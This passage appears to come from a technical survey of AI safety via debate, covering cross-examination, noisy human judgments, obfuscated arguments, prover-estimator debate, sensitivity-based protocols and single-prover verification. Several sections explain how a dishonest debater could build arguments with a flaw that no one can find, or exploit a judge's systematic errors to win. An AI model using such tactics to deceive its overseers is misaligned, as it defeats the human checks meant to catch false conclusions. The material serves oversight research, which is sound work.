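The judge's time falls from O(*S* log *T*) to O(*l* log *T*), where *l* is the length of a question to the oracle. For study 212, the judge needs the study's text and Alice's verdict on it, but not her notes on the other studies. The debaters still need O(*T* log *T*) time, and the judge still makes a constant number of queries.

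Alice's account may have millions of entries, but nobody has to store or hash it if the judge can question copies of Alice. Each copy gets one question, such as "What did you write in entry 5,012?", and doesn't see the other copies' questions. Its answer can depend only on that question, so the answers to all possible questions form one fixed document. If the model samples its words at random, every copy has to use the same random seed.

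A copy that answers questions about all the disputed entries can hide an inconsistency between them. Suppose Alice's account has 61 accepted studies before study 212, a verdict that study 212 is flawed, and 62 accepted studies after it. A copy that gets all three questions can tell which step is in dispute and change the 62 to 61, whereas three copies that each get one question will give the original, inconsistent answers.

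This works only if the copies can't communicate and all start from the same point. A developer who runs both debaters can arrange that, but a client who rents computers from a stranger can't tell whether the stranger is starting fresh copies, so a hash is better for the client.

Barnes and colleagues report that, in theory, cross-examination also raises the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. This result requires debaters with unlimited computing power, because the account that Alice has to stick to may be exponentially long.

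The researcher can also leave the plan to Alice, with a request such as "Does caffeine improve learning in college students? Propose a plan, justify each step and carry it out." The debaters are then instructed to check the justification and execute the plan, and Bob can object to any step of either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge's workload stays the same. Their efficiency guarantee for the debaters covers only the work done once Alice has a plan, because finding a good plan may be much harder than checking it.

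### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a flaw is clear, and one person may answer differently on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also study an oracle that answers at random, with a fixed probability of yes for each question. The review's conclusion is then random too. Alice claims that carrying out the plan would lead to "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and the protocol has to distinguish this from a probability of at most 1/3.

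Letting Alice write down the raters' answer for each study no longer works. Suppose that 40 studies have results she doesn't like, and that a rater would find a clear flaw in each with probability 50%. She could write that raters found a clear flaw in all 40. Each answer would be believable by itself, but the chance that raters would actually give all 40 of those answers is about one in a trillion.

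Alice instead states probabilities, and both debaters take part in drawing the answers. For study 212, it might go as follows:

1. Alice says that a rater would find a clear flaw with probability 0.75.
2. Each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The two numbers are 0.62 and 0.55.
3. They add the numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, which is 0.17. This is below 0.75, so the answer is "flawed". Anything above 0.75 would have meant "not flawed".
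4. If Bob thinks that 0.75 is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then puts the question to many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 0.75.

If Bob never objects, they continue to the end of the plan, and the last answer decides the debate. The sum in step 3 is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 as long as one of the numbers is random and independent of the other, so a single honest debater can keep the draw fair. Cross-examination keeps the numbers independent because neither copy sees the other's number before choosing its own.

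Alice can still misstate her probabilities slightly, because no poll is exact. Whether this matters depends on how sensitive the plan is, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a number *K*, called the Lipschitz constant. If the probability of "yes" changes by at most δ for every question, the probability that the whole plan ends in "yes" must change by less than *K*δ.

Two plans with 1,000 questions each show how much *K* can vary:

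- One plan ends in "yes" only if every answer is yes. If raters always say yes, it is certain to do so. If they say yes 99.9% of the time, the probability drops to 37%. A change of 0.001 in the answers has changed the conclusion by 0.63, so *K* is more than 630.
- The other goes by the majority, and raters say yes to each question 90% of the time. Changing the conclusion takes a shift of about 0.4, so *K* is less than 2.5.

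The protocol limits Alice's shading so that its total effect on the probability of the conclusion is less than 1/150. To enforce this limit, the judge has to measure a disputed probability to within a small fraction of 1/*K*. Making a poll ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many answers, so the number of questions put to raters grows with *K*².

The table compares the three protocols, leaving out constant factors.

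| Protocol | Judge's time | Judge's questions to people | Honest debaters' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | *S* log *T* | Constant | *T* log *T* |
| Cross-examination | *l* log *T* | Constant | *T* log *T* |
| Cross-examination with noisy answers | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² | *K*² *T* log *T* |

With noisy answers, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict raises this probability to 99%.

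Without a debate, people could answer all of the plan's questions, of which there are at most *T*. The protocol therefore saves human work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. The plan that needs 1,000 yes answers does not meet this condition, since *K*² is about 400,000. If *K* stays constant as a plan gets longer, the number of human answers does too.

Even then, with the constants in the proof, the judge polls 192 × (150*K*)² × ln 100 raters, or about 20 million when *K* = 1. For a review of 1,000 studies, having people judge every study would be far less work. Other constants are possible, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose different ones when they checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. A looser margin also greatly reduces the number of raters, since about 400 answers are enough to measure a probability to within five percentage points. But that margin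 suits only plans in which errors of this size at every step don't change the conclusion.

### How many bits the judge reads

The number of questions put to people doesn't measure how much the judge has to read before asking them. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge needs to read to decide it. They use cross-examination to show that this is at most log₂ *s* + 3 for a circuit with *s* gates, or 23 bits for 2<sup>20</sup> gates.

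The proof depends on Bob always being able to find an error when there is one. Alice argues that the output is 0. If she is right, she writes the true value of every gate and there is no error to find. If she is wrong but still writes 0 for the output, at least one value is false, and Bob goes through the gates from the inputs upwards until he reaches the first gate with a false value. Both inputs of that gate have their true values, so the value Alice wrote for it can't follow from them.

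The same paper gives another method, which suits shallow circuits. The debaters trace a path from the circuit's output down to a bit of the question. At each AND gate on the path, Alice picks an input and claims that it is 0, and at each OR gate, Bob picks an input and claims that it is 1. The judge reads one bit for each layer, plus the bit of the question at the end. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads 1,001 bits, while cross-examination needs only 23.

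Cross-examination also explains why a judge who reads O(log *n*) bits can decide every problem in PSPACE/poly. A separate argument shows that such a judge can't decide any others. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads ℓ bits can look in fewer than 2<sup>ℓ</sup> places, so the debaters can leave out every round that the judge would never look at. If ℓ is *a* log₂ *n*, at most *n*<sup>*a*</sup> rounds remain. A table of what the judge does in each case also has polynomial size, and it serves as the hint that PSPACE/poly allows.

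Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. But 20 is the minimum for any problem that depends on all million bits, and their method may need more. For example, if judging the original debate takes a circuit with *n*³ gates, the judge reads 63 bits, which is still very few.

These figures apply to debaters with unlimited computing power and to circuits without human judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both restrictions among their open problems, along with the case where the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters don't know.

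### One judgment decides the debate

These protocols are efficient because a single judgment settles the whole dispute, so the result is only as reliable as that judgment. Suppose the human judge misjudges 1% of studies, or ten out of 1,000, and would make the same mistakes if asked again. Ten mistakes might not affect the conclusion of a review done entirely by people, but one is enough to decide a debate. Even if Alice has described all 1,000 studies correctly, Bob can win by objecting to one of the ten that the judge gets wrong. If Bob knows where the judge tends to make mistakes, a judge who is right 99% of the time could decide nearly every debate wrongly.

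Asking more raters helps if their mistakes are random slips, as in the protocol for noisy answers, but not if most of them share a misconception.

The theorems avoid this problem by defining the judge's answer as the right one, so even when these protocols work as intended, they save human effort but don't correct human judgment. By that definition, Alice was wrong to describe the ten studies accurately, because she should have predicted what the judge would say. Training would teach her to give the judge's answer for all ten, and Bob would then have nothing to object to. The debate would produce the review that the judge would have written with unlimited time, including the ten mistakes.

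Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that the judge's oracle is likely to be flawed in practice. Developers usually collect a limited number of human ratings and train a reward model to imitate them, which adds more errors. The paper leaves open whether debate can still work if the oracle is wrong about a small set of questions, or about a random selection of them. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that training explores enough strategies.

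The debaters' predictions must also be reliable. In the protocol without noise, an honest Alice has to predict every answer correctly, because Bob can win by pointing to any mistake. If she is wrong about one question in 1,000, a plan with 1,000 questions will contain at least one error 63% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume too much of AI systems, and ask whether debaters with only an approximate idea of human judgment would be enough.

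A single question may also take a lot of reading. The judge can't tell whether study 212 has a clear flaw without reading most of it, and the last claim in a debate often makes sense only in context. Barnes and colleagues also gave their judges the rounds before the final one, because the judges might need them to understand the dispute. They aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The formulas account for this reading only through *l*, the length of a question.

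Finally, the protocols require a version of the whole computation in which people can judge every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impractical because a model can learn shortcuts during training that let it answer a question quickly, while a justification that people could follow might be as long as the model's training data. Li and colleagues make a similar point about debaters repeatedly splitting claims into smaller ones. If each claim is split into 99 others, five rounds of splitting produce about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom level. Cross-examination reduces the judge's work to one question, but an honest debater still has to go through all of those claims.

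## Arguments whose flaw the honest debater cannot find

In refereed delegation, both provers run the same program, and in the caffeine review, Bob can find Alice's error by carrying out the same plan. This method fails if Alice can choose her own argument and the argument is too long for anyone to write out. Bob may then know that her conclusion is false, for instance because he reached the opposite conclusion by another route, but not know which of her steps is wrong.

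Debates about long arguments have to be recursive. Alice supports her claim with a few subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, Alice supports that one the same way, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. With ten subclaims for each claim and ten levels, the full argument has ten billion claims at the bottom, and the judge looks at one. In the PSPACE theorem, this works because Bob has unlimited computing power, so he always picks a false subclaim when Alice's claim is false. If Bob has to guess, he will usually pick a true subclaim and lose.

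### Obfuscated arguments

The problem got its name in 2020 from Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, which reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. Its simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048 has prime factors. RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes and is far too big to factor by known methods, but a fast primality test shows that it isn't prime.

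The smaller factor can't exceed the number's square root, so a dishonest debater only has to rule out factors up to that point. They pick a number *X* and claim that no prime factor lies below *X* and none lies from *X* up to the square root. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But a debater who could always tell which one was false could factor the number by repeating this about a thousand times with different values of *X*.

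The honest debater can also offer an argument, consisting of the result of the primality test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that this proof must contain a mistake somewhere in its many steps. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who insists that it has a flaw but can't point to it. If the judge checks a few steps, they will always be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

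Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool anyone. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence that there is none. They are more worried about ordinary-sounding arguments, and they describe how to construct them.

Suppose *F* is false and Alice wants to defend it. She picks a statement *A* that is 50% likely to be true as far as either debater can tell, and claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. If *A* is false, her first claim is wrong, and if *A* is true, her second claim is wrong because a true statement can't imply a false one. She then defends each claim in the same way, using a new statement that is 50% likely to be true. After two levels she has made four claims, exactly one of them false. After twenty levels there are about a million claims,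 still with only one false, so if Bob picks at random, he reaches the false claim about once in a million debates.

### What the human debates showed

The recipe came from the experiments with physics questions in which Barnes and colleagues had developed cross-examination. To stand in for an ignorant but careful judge, they chose people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about a floating iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and saw no way to find the flaw in these except by looking at every claim.

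The honest arguments weren't much easier to judge. Two that Barnes and Christiano published had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. At the bottom level, the two sides often disagreed only slightly, at most over whether a claim was almost 100% or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

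An earlier rule change was meant to help the honest debater steer the debate. Barnes described it in an interview with Filan (2021): a debater could give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to examine next. Honest debaters would regain those points by exposing a lie, while dishonest debaters would find nothing and lose them. But this helps only if the honest debater knows where the lie is, which obfuscation prevents.

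The experimental evidence is weaker than later papers suggest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in these experiments, but Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the effect in experiments. The team had written a number of such arguments and, after reviewing them, judged that a practised debater could get good at producing them. Barnes could imagine recognizing a suspicious argument in mechanics but not in quantum physics. The logical recipe doesn't depend on this evidence, but it doesn't establish how often a dishonest debater can find suitable statements about a real question.

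Barnes and Christiano nevertheless lowered their expectations for debate. They had hoped it could verify any conclusion supported by an argument whose steps people could understand, even if the argument was exponentially long. They now thought a judge could trust an argument only if checking randomly chosen claims would expose any flaw, either because the argument is small or because it fails only when many of its claims are false. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. In complexity theory terms, they lowered their expectations from PSPACE to MA, the class of questions for which a "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that a randomized computer can check in polynomial time.

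One idea for restoring the original hope was to let Bob test Alice on a problem whose answer he already knows. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how this might work for factoring. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice where the factors of the product lie. If she can't answer, he can continue the debate with this number instead of the original one, and he knows which range to pick. For this to work, the fresh copy must be unable to tell his number from a real one.

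However, for some problems it is hard to produce an example along with its solution. The post mentions proof-of-work puzzles, where the solver must find a string that gives a prescribed result when hashed. Bob can't easily make up a puzzle like this that he already knows how to solve, so he can't use one as a trap.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the false subclaim, and only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong. With *d* levels and *q* subclaims for each claim, the debate goes as follows:

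1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
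4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into an answer to the claim. The answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If it differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she earns the difference times the stake for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she pays that amount.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they return to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
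6. At the bottom level, a person judges the claim. Alice earns or pays the difference between this judgment and Bob's probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.

Whatever Alice earns, Bob loses. The stakes grow each round by a factor ρ, fixed in advance, and reach 1 at the end. Alice also gets a small initial reward of 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

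Suppose Alice falsely says that a large number is prime. She splits the range in which the smaller factor must lie into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he gives her answer a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one of the ten parts contains the factor and that each is equally likely, so each subclaim has a 90% probability of being true. But every draw contains one false subclaim, so the rule always gives "not prime". This agrees with Bob's 0, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison.

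Alice then has to pick a part. Suppose a person could check it directly. If she says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says that 90% is too high. She can expect to gain only if she has some idea where the factor is. If neither side can find the flaw, Bob wins here, whereas Alice would win in the original recursive debate.

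### Stability

This protection has a downside for an honest Alice. Suppose ρ = 4 and she gives a correct 100-step proof, split into ten parts of ten steps each. If Bob honestly gives her conclusion a probability of 1, he loses only the initial reward of 1/4³, or about 0.016.

But Bob can do better by lying. He gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and says that one of the 100 steps is wrong, with each equally likely to be the one. That gives each of the ten parts a probability of 90% and each step a probability of 99%. These numbers are consistent, so Alice earns nothing until the last round, when a person confirms the step she picked and she earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Bob's probability for the conclusion is far off, but his probability for each step is only slightly off, so he loses less than he would by telling the truth.

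Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. *An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the claim above it is wrong with probability at most ρε.* This must hold for every ε and every claim that might come up, however the errors are arranged. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, a 10% chance of error in each can make the claim certain to be false, so ρ is 10. If a claim instead follows the majority of studies of a drug, and two thirds of them find that the drug works, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 4.

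According to the July 2026 revision, an earlier version of the definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim by itself, and joined the paper as authors.

Without stability, the protocol is less useful but still safe. An honest estimator can still limit the payoff of a prover who lies, but it can't reward a true conclusion if every argument the prover can find for that conclusion is unstable. The prover needs only one stable argument, and training should teach it to use that argument instead of the unstable ones.

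Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same, but prover-estimator debate rejects both. How much this matters depends on how many questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small where people weigh many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science or law, but not in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a proof checker such as Lean and debate the rest.

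### What the theorem promises

The main theorem has one part for each debater:

*Suppose that, on all but a share γ of questions, Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable. Then she has a strategy that earns her at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average on all but a share 2γ of questions, whatever Bob does. Conversely, for every strategy of Alice's, stable or not, Bob has a reply that keeps her average payoff to at most c/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly.*

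Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. Alice gets a higher reward for honesty than for lying as long as η is small compared with 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>.

To build Bob's reply, the proof starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. If a test based on Alice's abilities distinguishes his probabilities from the true answers, he adjusts them to defeat that test and looks for another. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains. Alice then can't tell his estimates from the truth, so on average she can't gain by challenging them.

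Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers. It proves only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find him. The bound on his size is O(*q* 2<sup>3*q*</sup> *n d*²/η²) operations for a question of *n* bits, where each operation may consult Alice. The factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10<sup>89</sup> for 99, so the theorem is useful only if each claim has a small, fixed number of subclaims.

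A second theorem shows that, after training, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if the conditions on her arguments fail on at most a share ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> of questions. For ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 1%, she is right more than 95% of the time if the conditions fail on no more than about 2 questions in a million. If η is set to the same share and each claim has ten subclaims, the bound on Bob exceeds 10<sup>22</sup> operations for each bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. A trained Bob might need far fewer, but the proof doesn't show that.

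### Letting chance pick the subclaim

Li and colleagues replaced the estimates with a simpler test. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random. He doesn't have to know or guess which of her answers are false.

Suppose a social scientist's AI system, Alice, claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers support it. She says that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can read just one of the 66, picked at random, and catch a lie with probability at least 17/66, a little more than 1 in 4.

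If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single lie could have produced the majority. Bob would catch that lie only 2% of the time by checking one of the 50 at random, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can instead show that one change would overturn her conclusion. If the protocol allows ρ = 4, Alice then loses immediately. She would also lose with 65 papers, since Bob's chance of catching a lie would be 16/65, just under 1/4, so she needs at least 66.

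The rule applies even when the claim is true. If exactly 50 papers support the assumption, an honest Alice has to find another argument for it. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable where people make imprecise judgments, because a conclusion that depends on every one of 50 such judgments is suspect anyway.

### Fractional block sensitivity

For rules other than majority voting, Bob measures how sensitive an argument is by its fractional block sensitivity, ρ. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing every answer would reverse the conclusion. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) defines ρ as the solution to a packing problem. Each sensitive block gets a weight of zero or more, and the blocks containing any one subclaim can weigh at most 1 in total. The largest possible total weight of all the blocks is ρ.

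For example, suppose the majority of three studies decides the result, and Alice says that all three support her. Reversing any two studies changes the result, so each of the three pairs is a sensitive block. Each study belongs to two pairs, so each pair can have weight 1/2, and ρ = 3/2. If her claim needed all three studies, each study would be a block by itself and could have weight 1, so ρ would be 3.

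Assigning weights to the subclaims instead gives the same number, provided that every sensitive block weighs at least 1 and the total weight is as small as possible. In the majority example, each study gets weight 1/2, which again adds up to 3/2. The two totals are always equal, by a standard theorem about such optimization problems.

Bob picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she answered falsely form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of her false answers with probability at least 1/ρ. With the three studies, his chance of picking a false answer is at least 2/3, since at least two of her answers must be false.

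Fractional block sensitivity comes from research on how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with a closely related measure, the number of bits a randomized verifier has to read to check a claim about an input. An argument is ρ-stable in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ, so both protocols can handle the same arguments.

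### The cost of a deeper argument

With several levels, Alice splits whichever subclaim Bob picks, and Bob tests the new argument and picks again. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's. If she starts with a false answer, each pick lands on another false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. After *d* levels, the judge therefore catches her with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. Catching her almost every time requires repeating the debate a number of times proportional to ρ<sup>*d*</sup> and accepting her answer only if she wins all of the repetitions.

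Without the sensitivity test, Bob might have to check all *q*<sup>*d*</sup> claims at the bottom if he can't find the flaw. The table compares the cases with and without the test for *q* = 99 and ρ = 4.

| Levels | Claims at the bottom | Chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Debates needed to catch it 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | At least 1 in 4 | 17 |
| 2 | 9,801 | At least 1 in 16 | 72 |
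| 3 | 970,299 | At least 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | At least 1 in 1,024 | About 4,700 |

Each debate takes one human judgment. With five levels, Alice also has to answer 495 subclaims per debate, or about 2.3 million across the 4,700 debates, instead of 9.5 billion.

There is no saving if ρ is as large as *q*, as in a debate about a program that runs for a million steps. Alice can claim that both halves of the run are correct, then that both halves of one of those halves are, and so on for 20 levels. Each claim needs both of its subclaims, so ρ = *q* = 2 and ρ<sup>*d*</sup> is about a million. A Bob who picks at random would catch a single wrong step about once in a million debates. Bisection settles the same dispute in 20 rounds because the honest prover can check the other prover's claims against its own trace.

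### Two kinds of guarantee

Although the two protocols accept the same arguments, they don't promise the same things.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| The guarantee against a lying Alice holds for | The average over many questions | Every question |
| Bob's task | Give probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth | Measure sensitivity and pick at random |
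| Bob's best strategy depends on | Alice's strategy | Only the argument in front of him |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice leading | Dominant strategies |

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has a good reply to each strategy of Alice's, but he may need a different one whenever she changes hers. They therefore recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice, so that he can catch up. An average over questions also means that Alice can get away with lies on some of them.

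In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither has to know what the other will do. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate. An honest Bob follows the same instructions against any opponent, and if Alice's answer is false, he almost always wins with enough repetitions. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

Repetition matters a great deal because a lying Alice might win a single debate almost as often as an honest one. With five levels and ρ = 4, she might win 1,023 times out of 1,024. Training on single debates would therefore give a developer a very weak signal in favour of honesty. Prover-estimator debate has the same weakness, since the difference in payoff between honesty and lying shrinks with 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>.

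Both protocols also require Alice to know the correct answers to her subclaims. If she knows something only from a pattern in her training data and can't break it down into subclaims she can answer, neither protocol gives her a way to defend it.

### Why a better protocol needs other assumptions

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. They make the task as easy as possible by assuming that Bob is honest and combining him and the judge into a single checker. The checker sees Alice's entire argument, can ask her anything, and can choose each question to the oracle for human judgment based on the earlier answers. Each claim at the bottom depends on a different question to the oracle.

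*If every step of the argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup> questions.*

The proof constructs two worlds in which people judge some claims differently. Alice's conclusion is true in one and false in the other, but she argues identically in both. The checker can't ask about every claim, so it asks about some only rarely. The proof finds a sensitive block of these rarely checked claims and reverses the judgments in it. This changes whether the conclusion is true, but a checker that asks *m* questions detects the difference with probability at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

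If 50 of 99 papers are favourable, for example, ρ is 50, and a checker that looks at ten papers has at most a 20% chance of telling the two worlds apart. With five levels and ρ = 4, a checker needs at least 1,004 questions to be right 99% of the time. The protocol asks 4,700, which is less than five times this minimum.

Doubly-efficient debate needs only one question to a person. This is consistent with the bound because Bob's own predictions of human judgments also count as questions, and he may have to make a prediction for every bottom-level claim.

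The bound applies to each argument separately, so changing the rules of debate can't help with a delicate argument if the only way to learn about its claims is to ask about them one at a time. Any improvement requires knowing more about the judgments or the debaters. For instance, if several claims depend on the same question, one answer settles them all, which is why the proof requires the questions to be different. Li and colleagues also note that the robustness condition in Chen and colleagues' work on a single prover is a special case of a small ρ.

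Factoring shows how much such knowledge can help. A checker that can only ask whether each range contains a factor has to go through the ranges one by one, because it has no way to infer one answer from another. But arithmetic connects the answers, so a primality test can show that at least one range contains a factor without examining any of them. Nobody has found a comparable test for human judgments. Li and colleagues also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol does not do. This ability might let him exploit the limits of what she can compute.

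## When a single prover is enough

Using a second prover doubles the amount of computation, and it protects the client only if at least one of the two is honest. The client would avoid both problems if one prover could convince the referee by itself. That depends mainly on whether the computation consults an oracle, such as a person.

### Programs without an oracle

For a fully specified program, one prover is enough in principle. The first protocols that let a single prover establish everything in PSPACE were impractical, because the prover needed about 2<sup>*S*²</sup> steps for a program with *S* bits of memory. A program with 20 bits of memory has only about a million possible memory states, yet the prover would have needed about 2<sup>400</sup> steps. Later protocols reduced the prover's work to a polynomial in the size of the computation.

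The layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum relies on no unproven assumption but takes more rounds for deeper circuits. Kilian's 1992 protocol takes a constant number of rounds but relies on a collision-resistant hash function. The prover writes a proof that the referee can check by reading a few random places, commits to it with a Merkle tree, and then reveals only the places the referee picks. Cryptographers call this a succinct argument, where "argument" means that soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power.

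| Protocol | What the client assumes | Rounds | Provers' work | Referee's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two provers, bisection | One honest prover and a secure hash function | Grow with the logarithm of the number of steps | Running the program and hashing its states | Grows with the logarithms of the steps and the memory |
| Two provers, one round | One honest prover and private questions | 1 | Polynomial in the circuit's size | Grows with the input and the depth |
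| One prover, layer by layer | Nothing about the prover | Grow with the depth | Polynomial in the circuit's size | Grows with the input and the depth |
| One prover, Kilian's argument | A secure hash function | Constant | Polynomial in the program's running time | Grows with the input |

For an ordinary program, the second prover mainly reduces the provers' work. Having two provers each run a neural network honestly still takes far less computation than having one prover run it with a cryptographic proof. Canetti and colleagues showed that a second prover also makes a one-round protocol possible without cryptography.

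With cryptography, a single prover can convince the referee without being asked any questions. *How to Delegate Computations Publicly* (Kalai, Paneth and Yang, 2019) gives a scheme for every polynomial-time computation in which the prover sends one message that anyone can check. It needs public setup data and an assumption about groups with bilinear maps. Earlier schemes needed assumptions that were less standard, or treated a hash function as if it were random. Treating a hash function this way can fail. A message quoted in *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)* (Gjøsteen, 2025) describes an attack, published in January 2025, on proofs that take their random questions from a hash function. This problem doesn't arise when a referee tosses real coins during the protocol.

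A second prover can help even when both are dishonest. *Verifiable computation using multiple provers* (Blumberg, Thaler and colleagues, 2014) presents Clover, a system that questions two provers who can't talk to each other, much as police question two suspects in separate rooms. At the time, single-prover systems based on interactive proofs were efficient only for a narrow class of computations. Systems based on arguments handled more programs, but their setup took so much computation that it was worthwhile only over many runs. Clover handled problems that the interactive-proof systems couldn't handle efficiently, and it performed at least as well as the best argument systems, although it still required setup computation. Its client has to keep the provers apart, which bisection doesn't require.

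### The parity of a thousand answers

The efficient single-prover methods need the program's code, so they can't handle computations that ask a person questions. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. The proof uses a random oracle, which answers each new question at random and repeats its answer if asked again. For some computations of *t* steps, a referee with one prover must ask the oracle a number of questions proportional to *t*, which is about as many as it would need to do the whole computation itself.

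For example, suppose a parity program asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Changing any one answer changes the result.

Suppose the number is odd and an honest prover convinces the referee of this. If the answer to question 412 were flipped, the number would be even, but a dishonest prover could still argue for "odd" by sending the same messages as the honest prover, as if the answer had not changed. The referee could detect the lie only by asking question 412.

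If the referee asks *m* questions, the probability that they include one chosen at random is at most *m*/1,000. A referee that accepts true claims at least two thirds of the time will therefore accept this false one with probability at least 2/3 − *m*/1,000. To lower that probability to one third, the referee has to ask at least 334 questions.

Barbara and colleagues show that interaction doesn't get around this, since the dishonest prover can keep up the pretence for any number of rounds. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help either, because lying about question 412 takes no more computation than answering it honestly. A hash commitment would only bind the prover to a list containing one false answer.

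With two provers, the referee needs to ask only one question. Each prover keeps a running parity of the answers, and the referee uses bisection to find where the two parities first differ. Within ten rounds, it finds that both provers report "even" after question 411 but disagree after question 412. The referee asks question 412 and learns who lied. However, the honest prover must know all 1,000 answers.

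### Computations that survive a few wrong answers

Few tasks are as sensitive to wrong answers as parity. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that one prover is enough for ε-robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if, for every input, its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. They consider this a natural condition for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes would overturn isn't worth much.

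Suppose a plan asks a million questions and its conclusion stays correct even if up to 1% of the answers are wrong. A prover that defends a false conclusion must have given more than 10,000 false answers. A referee that checks 200 answers at random has about a 13% chance of finding none of them, and one that checks 460 has about a 1% chance. A plan with a billion questions and the same error tolerance, ε, would need no more checks, because the number needed for a given chance of missing every false answer depends only on ε.

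The referee also has to know that the conclusion follows from the answers, and it can't run the plan itself. The protocol separates the two tasks:

1. The prover carries out the plan, lists every question with its answer, and sends the root of a Merkle tree over the list.
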